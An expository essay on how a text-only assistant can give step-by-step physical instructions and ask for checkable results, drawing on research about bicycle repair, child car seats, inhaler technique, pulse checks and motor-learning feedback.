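The following advice is inferred from this evidence, and not all of it has been tested directly. First, an assistant should give one action per message. The directors in the Lego experiment usually split the instructions for even a single block into two steps, finding it and placing it, and waited for a sign of understanding after each. An assistant can do the same when a part is hard to recognise. For example, it can write "Find the small metal cylinder with a hole through its side. What else is in the bag with it?" and leave the placement for the next message. The answer can reveal that the person has the wrong cylinder before they use it. When the part is obvious, finding and placing it can be one action.

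Parts need names that stay accurate throughout the task. Pairs who could both see the blocks used words like "this" and "here" in 31% of their turns, compared with 11% for pairs separated by the barrier, who hardly ever said "here" or "like this". The same problem is less obvious in written instructions. "The top bolt" becomes the bottom bolt when someone turns the bicycle upside down, and "the loose end" is no longer loose once it is fastened. "The bolt with the six-sided hole" and "the side with the chain" stay accurate after both changes.

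Left and right need a stated viewpoint, because they are reversed for someone facing the front of a bicycle compared with someone sitting on it. The assistant can say at the start that left and right always mean the rider's. Clockwise also depends on viewpoint, since a nut that turns clockwise when seen from one side turns anticlockwise when seen from the other. The assistant can specify the direction by writing "clockwise as you face the nut".

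Each instruction should include the result the person ought to see or feel. Someone told only to "tighten the nut" has to decide when to stop, while someone told to "tighten the nut until you can't turn it with your fingers" can notice their own mistake without another message. In an exercise, this wording also draws attention to the effect of a movement instead of the limb.

Warnings have to come before the action, because people start before the instruction ends. The Lego builders began moving a block into position, on average, about half a second before the director had finished saying where it went. One builder started reaching for a block before hearing which one to take. Someone holding cutters who reads "Cut the brown wire, after checking that the power is off" may likewise cut the wire before reading about the power. The assistant should send the check first and mention cutting only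 after the person reports the result.

Before any step that can't be undone, such as cutting, drilling, gluing or turning the power back on, the assistant should ask for a particular fact and end the message there. Writing "wait for my reply" above the next instruction works less well, because an impatient person will read on.

### Refitting a bicycle wheel

Suppose someone has taken off the front wheel of a bicycle that has rim brakes and a quick-release lever, which clamps the wheel in place without tools. They ask how to put it back. A typical long answer might be:

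> "Slide the wheel into the fork and make sure it's properly seated. Tighten the nut on the right, then close the lever firmly until the wheel is secure. The lever should be on the left. Reconnect the brake and check that the wheel is centred and spins freely. Don't forget that the brake needs to be open before you put the wheel in. You're ready to ride!"

An experienced cyclist would find nothing false in this until the last sentence. A beginner can't yet judge what counts as "properly seated", "firmly" or "secure", and can't tell whose right is meant. By the time they read which side the lever goes on and that the brake needs to be open, the wheel is already in. Finally, the assistant tells the person to ride when it knows nothing about what they did.

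The same content works better as six messages, each sent only after a satisfactory reply to the one before.

| Message | Reply needed before the next message |
|---|---|
| "Left and right will always mean your left and right when you're sitting on the saddle. Before the wheel goes in, look at the two rubber brake pads. Is the gap between them wide enough for the tyre?" | The tyre will fit. If not, the next message explains how to open the brake. |
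| "Don't close the lever yet. Hold the wheel so that its lever is on the left, and lower the fork until the slots at the bottom sit over the axle. Let the bicycle's weight rest on the wheel. Where is the axle in each slot?" | The axle is at the very top of both slots. |
| "Keep the bicycle upright. On the right-hand end of the axle there's a nut. Turn it clockwise, as you face it, a little at a time, and swing the lever towards the fork after each turn. Stop when the lever starts to feel stiff as it points straight out from the wheel. Where does it start to feel stiff?" | It gets stiff when it points straight out. |
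| "If the lever closes easily, the wheel can come loose while you ride. Push it all the way closed with your palm, so that it lies alongside the fork. It should take enough force to leave a mark on your hand. How hard was it to close?" | It was hard to close and left a mark. |
| "Now close the brake and squeeze the front brake lever. What do the two pads touch?" | Both pads press on the metal rim, and neither touches the tyre. |
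| "Don't ride yet. Lift the front of the bicycle and hit the top of the tyre downwards with your fist. What does the wheel do?" | It doesn't shift in the fork. |

Disc brakes or a different axle would need different steps, but the assistant could still use the person's replies to catch mistakes. If the person says that the lever "went in no problem", the assistant should ask them to open it, turn the nut another half turn and try again. With the long answer, the same person would have pushed the lever, thought it felt firm enough and gone for a ride. The fourth message first explains why the lever needs force, because someone who is afraid of breaking it might otherwise stop too soon.

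Most of the questions can't be answered with "yes" or "done". The first one can, but the person would soon notice a mistake there, because the tyre wouldn't go between the pads.

### When to group steps

If an assistant asks for confirmation after every screw, people will get annoyed and stop answering. Chan, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM-Based Voice Assistant Interaction*, watched 12 people make a salad with a voice assistant built on GPT-3.5. The participants often interrupted when its replies ran too long, which supports keeping steps short. But some also carried on without waiting for confirmation, or asked about a step they had already finished. An assistant can't make people reply before they continue working.

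A few well-chosen questions don't seem to bother people much. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant helped 180 participants with everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half the participants first answered two questions about what they wanted. They were more satisfied with the assistant than the other half were, and most didn't think answering took much extra effort.

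However, the questions made people worse at catching mistakes. People who had answered them spent 55 seconds reading each response, against 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the responses that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39%. They were also more likely to accept a mistake about something a question had covered. These were shopping and travel decisions, but the same could easily happen with a bicycle. Someone who has just told the assistant what kind of axle they have may assume that everything it then says about the axle is right. This is another reason to ask about results, such as how the lever felt, and to limit other questions to the few that could change the instructions.

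A rough calculation shows when a question is worth the interruption. Suppose a reply takes 20 seconds, and a mistake takes one minute to fix if the person finds it at once but ten minutes if they find it three steps later. Asking takes everyone 20 seconds and saves nine minutes for those who have made the mistake. Asking therefore saves time overall if more than about 4% of people would make the mistake, or about 7% if the question catches only half of the mistakes. If the mistake could injure someone, asking is worthwhile at much lower rates.

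The assistant can safely group steps when they are easy to undo and the last one will show whether the earlier ones went well. For example, it could write, "Push a wooden peg into each of the eight holes along the edge, then lay the shelf on top. It should sit flat with no gap." One reply from the user covers all of these steps, because a missing or badly fitted peg will usually leave a gap or an empty hole. The assistant shouldn't group steps when one hides the result of another, as fitting a faceplate hides the wires behind it, or when one can't be undone.

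After the person has described the right result in detail in two or three replies, the assistant can give the next few steps together. If a reply is vague or wrong, the assistant should go back to one step at a time. People who want to know what the task involves can have an overview first, provided that it names the stages ("wheel in, lever closed, brake connected, then a test") without enough detail for anyone to start work from it.

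## Checks the person can carry out

Once the person has put the wheel back in the fork, an assistant that can't see it needs to ask for a check whose result depends on whether the wheel is in properly. Asking the person if it went in properly isn't enough, because most people will say yes, including most of those who got it wrong.

### Why "yes, it looks right" is weak evidence

People rarely volunteer problems. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chat assistant gives a poor answer. The five with little experience of using one for complicated tasks tended to give up without telling it what was wrong. Four of them hadn't known they could give feedback, and three said the assistant had never asked for it. Five people are too few to give a rate. They were also talking about the assistant's mistakes, and might well say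 even less about their own.

Asking people short questions can help them say what they want changed, but it may not help them say it clearly. Sharma and colleagues also had 20 people write documents with ordinary ChatGPT and with a version that made feedback easier, partly through a panel where the model asked short questions about what was wrong. With that version, the share of feedback messages that named a specific change rose from 66% to 91%. The share that was clearly worded rose only from 78% to 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. One of the people interviewed earlier struggled to describe where things in a chart were out of position, and someone looking at a crooked hinge has much the same difficulty.

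People also misjudge how well they can do something, especially after watching someone else do it. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) showed people a short video of a skill either once or 20 times, then compared how well they expected to do on a single attempt with how well they did.

| Skill | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 viewing | Actual after 20 |
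|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart (0 to 100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalking (rated 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze on a trackpad (0 to 100%) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

People who watched more expected a better result each time, but none of the differences in their actual performance was larger than chance would explain. Written instructions didn't have the same effect. People reading how to pull a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes were about as confident after a minute as after five seconds. A text-only assistant may therefore not create this false confidence, but many of its users will already have it. In a survey of 500 people by Kardas and O'Brien, 63% said watching others was the first help they looked for when learning a skill.

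Handling the objects reduced the false confidence. Museum visitors watched someone juggle bowling pins 20 times, then rated how much they had learned. After holding the pins for a minute without juggling them, they lowered their ratings from 3.1 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale. Others wrote a step-by-step explanation of the juggling instead, and their ratings hardly changed. An assistant could therefore ask someone to pick up the part, or get into the starting position, before asking whether they can manage the step.

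These experiments mostly measured what people expected before they tried. Afterwards, 58% of the moonwalkers who had watched 20 times thought they had done worse than they had predicted. People can correct their confidence when the result of an attempt is obvious, as with a failed moonwalk, but they may stay confident when the fault is hard to notice, such as a slightly loose car seat or a drifting elbow.

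### How much an answer is worth

Suppose 55% of people make an error, a rate borrowed from research on home exercise. If the assistant asks whether they did it right, 80% of those who made the error and 95% of those who didn't say yes. If the assistant asks them to do a check instead, the check catches 80% of errors and wrongly fails 10% of correct attempts. Apart from the 55%, these rates are guesses. For 1,000 people, they give the following results.

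| Evidence | People with the error | People without it | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 450 | 55% |
| "Yes, I did it right" | 440 | 428 | 51% |
| Passed one check | 110 | 405 | 21% |
| Passed two independent checks | 22 | 365 | 6% |

The yes is almost worthless because people give it nearly as often when they are wrong as when they are right. The general rule is easiest to write in odds, which are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error:

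odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of that answer with an error ÷ chance of that answer without one)

The starting odds that the step was done wrong are 55 to 45, or 1.22. A yes multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, which leaves them at about 1.03. A pass on a check instead multiplies the starting odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or 0.22, which lowers them to 0.27. If the checks were independent, each further pass would multiply the odds by 0.22 again, but 19% of people who did the step correctly would fail at least one of two checks.

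In practice, checks are rarely independent, because whatever makes one check miss an error often makes the next one miss it too. In the shoulder exercise, a thick towel wedged under the arm can stay there while the elbow drifts, so repeating the check will miss the drift again. Asking the person to feel whether the elbow moved relies on the same poor sense of position that let it drift. If a second check catches only 20% of the errors that got past the first, the chance of an error after two passes is 19%, hardly lower than after one. Facing a mirror and watching the gap between elbow and ribs would be a better second check, because the thickness of the towel doesn't affect what the person sees.

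### What makes a good check

A good check replaces an opinion with a measurement or a comparison. Instead of asking whether a shelf is level, the assistant can ask whether a marble placed on it rolls. The assistant should also decide what counts as a pass before the person replies, because otherwise it is too easy to accept "about two inches" as close enough.

As with the bicycle wheel, the assistant should ask for a result rather than agreement. "How far does the car seat move?" doesn't reveal which answer will let the person carry on, and the reply also shows whether the problem is small or large. The assistant can give the limit in its next message, but if the person might walk away before reading it, including the limit with the question is safer.

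A check has to be able to fail if the step was done wrong. A seat belt clicks into its buckle whether or not it runs through the correct slots in a child's car seat, so the click is no evidence that the belt is in the right place. In the formula above, such a check multiplies the odds by 1.

A check also has to be safe if it fails. Climbing to the top of a ladder would show whether it is steady, but the person could fall if it isn't. Standing on the bottom rung tests nearly the same thing from a few inches above the ground.

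| Weak question | Better check | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the shelf level?" | "Put a marble in the middle of the shelf and let go. Which way does it roll?" | It stays put. |
| "Is the hose tight?" | "Wrap a dry tissue around the joint and run the water for a minute. Where is the tissue wet?" | Nowhere |
| "Are you squatting low enough?" | "Put a chair behind you and do ten squats. On how many did you touch the seat?" | All ten |
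| "Is the child's car seat secure?" | "Hold the car seat where the belt passes through it and push it from side to side. How many inches does it move?" | One inch or less |

### Child car seats

Researchers have inspected thousands of car seats that parents fitted themselves, so we can compare what parents believed with what they had done. In the summer of 2011, trained technicians across the United States approached vehicles carrying children, inspected the seats and interviewed the drivers. The US road safety agency reported that 59% of car seats had at least one fault that could reduce protection in a crash, compared with 20% of booster seats, which simply raise an older child so that the adult belt fits (NHTSA, 2015).

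Of drivers with a car seat or booster, 73% said they were confident or very confident that they had set it up correctly. But 59% of the car seats belonging to these confident drivers had a fault, the same rate as for car seats overall. Confidence looks a little more useful when researchers separate the surest drivers from the rest. *Additional Analysis of National Child Restraint Use Special Study*, which draws on the same survey and combines car seats with boosters, found faults for 38% of drivers who chose the highest of five confidence levels, and for between 62% and 71% of drivers at each of the three lowest levels. An assistant could reasonably treat a person's doubt as a sign that something may be wrong, but it shouldn't assume the task was done correctly just because the person is certain.

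Schwebel, MacKay and colleagues (2025), in *Child restraint misuse*, had technicians inspect the seats of 1,477 drivers. On average, 85% of the components of each installation were correct, but only 11.9% of the seats were correct in every respect. This looks much worse than the 2011 result, probably mainly because the earlier survey ignored faults that were unlikely to matter in a crash. Getting most components right also helps to explain why parents are so confident. A parent who says "I followed the instructions" can be right about most of the installation and still have left the seat loose.

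Most components were correct 95% to 100% of the time, but a handful were correct less than half the time for some types of installation. An assistant should ask about the few components that often go wrong and matter most in a crash, because if it asked about all of them, most of its questions would cover components people rarely get wrong.

The usual test for a loose child car seat is to push and pull it sideways at the belt path, where the seat belt or anchor strap passes through it. The seat should move no more than one inch. In 2011, the technicians recorded a seat as loose only if it moved more than two inches, and 17% of forward-facing seats did.

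The test has all the properties of a good check, but a parent can still do it badly. The top of a well-fitted seat may move more than an inch, so pushing there could give a false alarm. An assistant should therefore describe the belt path before asking for the measurement. The survey doesn't show how accurately parents would do the test, because technicians did the pushing. A pass also doesn't rule out other faults, such as more than two inches of slack in the harness or a strap behind the child's arm, which each need a separate check.

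Parents can install car seats very well with remote help. In a trial with 1,509 people, Schwebel, MacKay and colleagues (2025, *Interactive Virtual Presence to Remotely Assist Parents With Car Seat Installation*) compared technicians who helped in person with technicians who helped over smartphone video and could draw on the picture. With in-person help, 97.7% of the items were correct, compared with 95.6% with remote help. The adjusted difference was within the 2.5-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

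Four months later, Schwebel, MacKay and colleagues (2026), in *Retention of learning from onsite versus remote child restraint check-up visits*, inspected the seats of 931 parents as they arrived. Parents who had received remote help had 92.2% of components correct, compared with 90.6% for those helped onsite. The gap was about the same after the parents had taken the seats out and refitted them alone. The researchers suggest that the remote group may have learned more because they had to do all the work themselves, whereas an onsite technician can help with it. If so, a text-only assistant would have the same advantage, although the remote technicians could see the seat and the assistant can't.

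There is less evidence about help without a picture. In a guide for technicians, Safe Kids (2020), a child safety organization, rates a video call as best, photos as better, and a telephone call with no picture as "still GOOD". These ratings are practical judgements, not measured results. Safe Kids also advises technicians to have parents find the label with the seat's model and expiry date, the child's height and weight, and both manuals before the call. This information would be equally useful to a text-only assistant, because parents can report it without judging their own work.

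The closest test of checks that parents carry out alone is *The influence of video prompting with embedded safety checks* (Zonneveld, Rasuratnam and Vladescu, 2025). Four people learned to install a car seat and fasten the harness using video steps with built-in safety checks, without instructions or feedback from a trainer. All four could still do it four weeks later. This is encouraging, but the study was tiny, and the videos may have helped more than the checks did.

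People may also drop out of longer procedures. *Child passenger safety implementation and evaluation of a virtual educational intervention* describes a 2021 programme that combined videos with a remote inspection. Of the 58 people who expressed interest, only 24 completed every step.

### Inhalers and teaching until it is right

People often get instructions for using an inhaler but no check afterwards, and many use it incorrectly. *Checking Inhaler Technique in the Community Pharmacy* reports that up to 92% of patients make at least one critical error and that technique has not improved in 40 years. *Improving Inhaler Technique through Face-to-Face and Multimedia Training* cites a study at an Ethiopian hospital in which 87% of patients had poor technique, although 79% said someone had taught them. At least 66% of the patients therefore had poor technique despite saying they had been taught.

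A demonstration isn't enough either. *How we teach children with asthma to use their inhaler* (McCrossan, Mallon and colleagues, 2022) reports that fewer than half of children use an inhaler correctly after only being shown how. This fits Kardas and O'Brien's finding that watching made people more confident but no better at the task.

Guidelines recommend that the patient demonstrate their technique at every visit while a clinician checks it against a list of critical steps. The clinician corrects any mistakes, and the patient tries again until the technique is right. Teach-back uses the same idea. A teacher asks the learner to explain or show what they have just learned, corrects any mistakes, and asks again until the learner gets it right.

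Training in person seems to work. *Interventions to improve inhaler technique for people with asthma* combines three studies of 258 adults and finds that face-to-face training multiplied the odds of correct technique by five. If a third of people would otherwise get it right, training would raise that to about 71%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 87%. The estimate covers verbal training in general, so it doesn't show how much teach-back adds.

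A text-only assistant can use only half of teach-back, because the person can explain the technique but can't show it. An explanation is still worth asking for because it can reveal a misunderstanding. Someone using a pressurised spray inhaler should breathe in slowly, while most dry powder inhalers need a fast, forceful breath, and a person who has confused the two will probably show it in their explanation. But someone can write "breathe in slowly" and then inhale too fast. Explaining the technique also won't make them doubt themselves if people respond as they did in the juggling experiment, where writing an explanation barely changed their confidence.

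The assistant can check some steps by asking for something the person can count or see, such as how many seconds they held their breath or whether any mist escaped from their mouth. A dose counter is less useful, because on many inhalers it goes down whenever the device releases a dose, even if most of the medicine ends up on the tongue. The speed of the breath is hard to check at home, so the assistant should ask the person to have a nurse or pharmacist watch them.

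The person watching also needs to know the technique. *Improving Inhaler Technique through Face-to-Face and Multimedia Training* mentions a small study in Addis Ababa in which 94% of pharmacy professionals used an inhaler poorly. The assistant can supply a checklist for the particular device, and the patient can bring the checklist along.

A person who does a task correctly once may not keep doing so. *Aerosol Therapy in Asthma* describes a study in which children recorded themselves using their inhalers at home, and 80% made an important mistake during the first week. These children were being investigated for asthma that was difficult to treat, so the rate is probably higher than for children in general. Still, an assistant that helps someone with a daily task should repeat the important checks from time to time, even if the person passed them all at the start.

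### The pulse check

First-aid courses used to teach members of the public to feel for a pulse before starting chest compressions. People turned out to be bad at this check, even though it is quick and safe and the pulse is either there or not. The international resuscitation guidelines of 2000 dropped it for lay rescuers.

More recent research shows how misleading pulse checks can be. In *Accuracy of breathing and radial pulse assessment by non-medical persons*, 450 people felt for a pulse at the wrist of a realistic simulator. They found the pulse 99% of the time when there was one, but they also reported a pulse 43% of the time when there was none. They may have been feeling the pulse in their own fingertips.

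People checking the simulator for a pulse were right 92% of the time overall. Working backwards from the percentages, the simulator must have had a pulse in about five out of six trials, so the overall figure mostly reflects these easier cases. If half of the collapsed people a rescuer meets have no pulse, there is still a 30% chance that the heart has stopped when the rescuer says "I can feel a pulse". The rescuer may then withhold compressions that could save the person's life.

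Even trained people often can't tell whether someone has a pulse. *Hands-free continuous carotid Doppler ultrasound for detection of the pulse* cites research in which only 38% of healthcare staff could correctly say within ten seconds whether there was a pulse in the neck. In another study, 45% of participants couldn't find a pulse that was present in heart surgery patients with adequate blood pressure. Guidelines now tell lay rescuers to check whether the person responds and is breathing normally, though judging breathing by telephone is also difficult.

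Anyone designing a check for an assistant should therefore test it on the kind of people who will use it, and count false passes and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide the more serious error. For the car seat, a false alarm means a few minutes of refitting for a parent, while a false pass could leave a child badly protected in a crash, so a strict limit of one inch makes sense even if some secure installations fail it.

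### After a failed or unclear result

The more common an error is, the more likely it is that someone who fails the check has made it. With the rates used earlier, 91% of people who fail have made the error, so the assistant should have them undo the step and do it again. If only 5% of people made the error, only about 30% of those who failed the same check would have made it. In that case, it makes sense to repeat the check before undoing the step, as long as the person doesn't continue with the task in the meantime.

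The assistant shouldn't let someone keep repeating a check until they get the answer they want. If a check misses one error in five and each try is independent, five tries on faulty work will produce at least one pass about two thirds of the time. A new result should replace the old one only if the person has changed something or found that they did the first check wrong.

When a check fails, repeating the original instruction is unlikely to help much. If a car seat moves three inches, the parent has already tried to tighten it, and "make it tighter" gives them nothing new to do. The assistant could suggest a different method: "Press down hard inside the car seat with one hand while you pull the strap tight with the other. Then push it from side to side again. How far does it move now?" It should also look for other mistakes, since *Additional Analysis of National Child Restraint Use Special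 Study* found that nearly half of the forward-facing seats with a fault had more than one.

An unclear answer such as "an inch or so" usually means the check was too hard, so the assistant should offer an easier one. A US quarter is just under an inch wide, so the parent could lay one beside the edge of the car seat, push the seat towards it, and say how far across the coin the edge moves. If the reply is "seems fine", the person may not have done the check. The assistant should treat this as no result, explain in a sentence why the check matters, and ask again.

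If a second attempt also fails or remains unclear, it is usually best to stop and get someone to look. A car seat should be checked by a certified technician, preferably before the child next travels in it, while a shelf may only need to be kept clear of heavy things until a friend can come round.

In an emergency, waiting for a clear result can do more harm than acting on a wrong one. When that is the case, the assistant should tell the person to act as if the worst were true. For example, a rescuer who can't tell whether a collapsed, unresponsive person is breathing normally should call for help and start compressions.

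## Giving feedback on a movement known only from reports

A check shows whether an attempt was good enough, but someone learning a squat or a throw also wants to know how to improve the next one. A coach can tell them by watching. A text-only assistant has only the learner's reports, so it needs to know which kinds of feedback help people learn and which of those it can honestly give from reports. Psychologists have studied feedback on movement for decades, but several of their best-known findings now look weaker than textbooks suggest.

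### Doing well in practice and learning

Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, asked 72 students to push a slide along a track in exactly one second, reversing direction twice on the way. Each student practised 140 times. Some saw their time on a graph after every movement, while others saw their times together after every 5, 10 or 15 movements.

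The time on the graph is knowledge of results. Telling a student that they had turned back too late would have been knowledge of performance. Two days later, the students did the task again without any graph, as a retention test, which shows what people have learned and not just what they can do with help.

During practice, the students who saw a graph after every movement did best. Their average time missed the target by 22 milliseconds, compared with 52 for those who saw a graph only after 15 movements. Two days later the order had reversed, and the students who had seen every result straight away were about twice as far off as those who had waited longest. All the groups were about equally consistent from one movement to the next, but the students used to frequent feedback had drifted away from the right time, apparently without noticing.

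Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, argue that only a later test can show whether a way of practising works. Trainers often see only the practice, and learners' preferences can mislead them too. In one study of keyboard training, trainees learned least from the schedules they liked best. An assistant that judged its feedback by how well the person did in the same conversation, or how much they enjoyed it, could easily settle on the wrong method.

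### The guidance hypothesis

The usual explanation for these results is the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed in a 1984 review. It holds that frequent feedback guides people to the right movement during practice, but they come to depend on it. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite summarise the prediction that feedback helps when people use it to reduce error but harms when they rely on it.

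Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016), in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, divide the hypothesis into three claims: that people who get feedback after every attempt neglect what they can see and feel for themselves, that attempts without feedback make them use that information, and that constant feedback leads them to change movements that were already close enough.

Simple arithmetic shows how the last of these could happen. Suppose someone throws beanbags at a marker, and the throws scatter to left and right of wherever they aim with a standard deviation of 35 cm. After each throw, they shift their aim by the full amount of the miss. The next miss then combines two random errors, the new one and the one they have just "corrected":

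next miss = new random error − last random error

If a well-aimed thrower whose throws have a standard deviation of 35 cm corrects for the full miss after every throw, the standard deviation rises to 35 × √2, or about 50 cm, so the feedback makes them worse. If they throw ten times and then correct once for the average miss, it rises only to about 37 cm. Real people don't correct so mechanically, but the calculation is a good reason to give feedback on a set of attempts rather than on each one.

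The best-known test of the hypothesis is a 1990 experiment by Winstein and Schmidt, which Schmidt and Bjork describe. One group received feedback after every attempt. The other received it half as often overall, after every attempt at first and then gradually less. The groups did about equally well during practice, but the group with less feedback did better afterwards, and its lead was larger after two days than after ten minutes. It did better even when the later test included feedback on every attempt, so the loss of familiar help doesn't fully explain the other group's worse performance.

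The evidence behind the original review was weaker. Schmidt and Shapiro describe two earlier experiments in which people who received feedback on 10% of attempts later did better than people who received it on all of them. But everyone got feedback ten times, so the first group had practised 100 times and the second only ten. Schmidt and Shapiro then gave two groups 102 attempts each, one with feedback after every attempt and the other after every third, and found no significant difference between them two days later.

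### Experiments that point the other way

Fujii and colleagues expected to confirm the guidance hypothesis but found the opposite. Twenty people wearing eye masks learned to reach for a target with a movement like a boxer's hook punch. A tone grew louder the further their elbow and shoulder coordination strayed from the intended pattern. Half heard it on every attempt and half on every second attempt. The next day, without the tone, those who had heard it on every attempt were more accurate.

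Groups of ten are small, but the task may explain the result. A movement time can only be too long or too short, whereas an arm movement can go wrong in many ways at once. Some researchers argue that findings from simple laboratory tasks don't apply to complex skills. On this view, a simple task leaves people with spare attention, so withholding feedback gives them useful work to do. A complex task may already take all their attention, in which case they need more help.

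*Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, a ski-simulator experiment with 27 people, fits this argument. On a later test, people who had received feedback on every attempt did best, followed by those who had received it on half, then those who had received none. *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped* (Van der Veer, Verbecque and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on children and found limited evidence that feedback after every attempt was best for the quality of a movement. All 13 studies it reviewed were of low quality.

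Other experiments favour giving feedback on some attempts but not all. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues (2024) had 60 young adults practise balancing on a seesaw, with a screen showing their position on 100%, 67%, 33% or none of the trials, depending on their group. Only the 67% group was better the next day than at the start. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues take this as support for the guidance hypothesis, but the groups did not differ significantly on any test, so the experiment doesn't establish that 67% is better than 33% or 100%. In *Optimizing Feedback Frequency in Motor Learning*, which used an overhead soccer throw, people who had received feedback on half of their attempts or had chosen when to get it later scored best.

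With this many small experiments, chance alone would make some of them favour almost any frequency. Combining them is more informative.

### What remains after correction for publication bias

*Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found no significant effect of reducing feedback, either during practice or on later tests. Most of the experiments were much too small to detect an effect reliably. Frequency may still matter, since the results varied a great deal, but the analysis leaves no good basis for recommending feedback on a particular percentage of attempts.

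Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) concluded from an earlier analysis that if giving less feedback does no general harm, it isn't needed after every attempt. This helps a text-only assistant, because few people want to stop and type after each squat.

Two other popular methods look much less effective once researchers correct for publication bias, the tendency for experiments with significant results to be published more often. One way to correct for it is to estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, then give extra weight to the non-significant results that did appear. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

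| Method | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Letting learners choose some part of their practice (later test) | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Directing attention outside the body (later test) | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Directing attention outside the body (immediate performance) | 0.26 | 0.01 |

An effect of 0.44 means the average person who had a choice does better than about 67% of those who didn't. For an effect of 0.11, the figure is 54%, and 50% would mean no benefit.

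The figures on choice come from *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022). In one of the first experiments it describes, people threw tennis balls with their weaker hand. Those who could ask for comments on their form whenever they wanted later threw more accurately, and with better form, than those who received comments on the same schedule without choosing it. But each group had only 12 people, and with groups that small, a difference usually has to exceed about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant. That is more than seven times the corrected estimate of about 0.11. If that estimate is right, any significant benefit found in an experiment of this size must be a large overestimate.

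More recent experiments also found little benefit. In *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, St Germain (2023) found no gain from letting people choose when to get feedback. *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* reports no gain for golfers who putted without seeing where the ball went, whether they were given a choice or just less feedback.

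Directing attention outside the body is called an external focus. A golfer with an external focus thinks about the club, and one with an internal focus thinks about their arms. Seven meta-analyses favoured an external focus, and many coaches now recommend it. McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, reanalysed the largest of them and found that the benefit mostly disappeared. The effects varied between experiments, so an external focus may still help in circumstances nobody has yet identified.

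Even if a cue that names an external target doesn't help anyone learn faster, a text-only assistant has a reason to use one. The user can report more reliably on "touch the chair with your hips" than on "bend your hips more".

### Speaking only when the error is large enough

Bandwidth feedback means commenting only when an error exceeds a set limit. It reduces feedback automatically as people improve, and it discourages them from correcting small random errors.

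In *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* (Sadowski, Mastalerz and Niznikowski, 2013), 30 boys learned a round-off followed by a backward somersault. Twenty-six coaches had chosen the four body positions that mattered most, such as the position at take-off. For 16 weeks, half the boys heard only about errors in those positions, while the other half heard about every error. Judges scored the first group about 6% higher the day after training ended and 7% higher a week later.

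The boys in the first group averaged 5.5 comments per session, compared with 7.9 in the other group, and the coaches chose which comments to leave out. The difference isn't huge, so the benefit may have come from concentrating on the errors that mattered. An assistant can do that too, by suggesting one change at a time. In *Relative frequency of knowledge of performance and motor skill learning*, boys learning a soccer throw-in received comments on one of eight aspects of their form at a time.

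But the assistant can't copy the way the coaches used silence. Sadowski and colleagues told both groups that no comment meant the attempt was correct. This works when a coach has watched the somersault. When a text-only assistant doesn't mention someone's knees, it is because it has no information about them, and the person may well take the silence for approval. The assistant can use a limit for something the person has measured, such as how far a throw landed from a marker, but it should say which parts of the movement it hasn't judged.

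### Asking the person to guess first

If people drift because they can't sense their own errors, practice at sensing them should help. Schmidt and Shapiro tested this three times by having students guess their time on the slide before seeing the actual time.

In the first experiment, students who had guessed during practice were closer to the target two days later, but only the men benefited. In the second, which used a faster movement, guessing made no significant difference overall. The third divided 78 students into three groups. One group saw their times as soon as they finished, another saw them after eight seconds, and the third also waited eight seconds but spent part of the wait guessing. Two days later, the students who had guessed were the most accurate, and those who had seen their times immediately were the least accurate.

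The case for guessing is therefore mixed, but the third experiment suggests that a short wait before feedback may itself help, because it gives people time to judge the movement. Feedback from a chat assistant comes after such a wait anyway.

If someone guesses where a throw went before measuring it, the assistant can also learn how good their judgement is. A person who thinks their throws are going straight when they are landing well to the right can't judge direction by feel, so the assistant should give little weight to "that felt straight" in later reports. The assistant can only check this for things the person can measure, and someone who judges direction well may still be bad at judging the angle of their elbow.

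The assistant also shouldn't let the person choose which attempts to report. *Self-Control of Haptic Assistance for Motor Learning* (Williams, Tseung and Carnahan, 2017) cites several studies in which people preferred to ask for feedback after attempts they thought had gone well. Someone who chooses what to type may do the same, so the assistant would hear mostly about the good throws. People also differ greatly in how much help they ask for. In the paper's own experiment, people tracing a curve could choose before each of 12 practice blocks whether a device would help guide their hand. One person never asked for it, and another asked 11 times.

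### What the assistant can honestly say

A text-only assistant can give knowledge of results whenever the person reports a measurement. If someone reports touching a chair on seven of ten squats, the assistant can say that three were too shallow. It can also find an average or a trend that the person might miss, as long as it uses only numbers they reported.

Good results don't show that the movement was good. Fujii and colleagues give the example of a stroke survivor who reaches for a cup by leaning forward instead of straightening the elbow. The person gets the cup, but moving this way can lead to pain and stiff joints over time. Similarly, a person can touch the chair on all ten squats with their heels off the floor.

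The assistant can't tell whether the heels lifted, so it has to give knowledge of performance as a conditional: "If your heels lifted, go down only as far as you can with them flat on the floor." The person can judge whether their heels lifted and, if so, knows what to change. If they reply that their heels lifted, the assistant can build on that answer.

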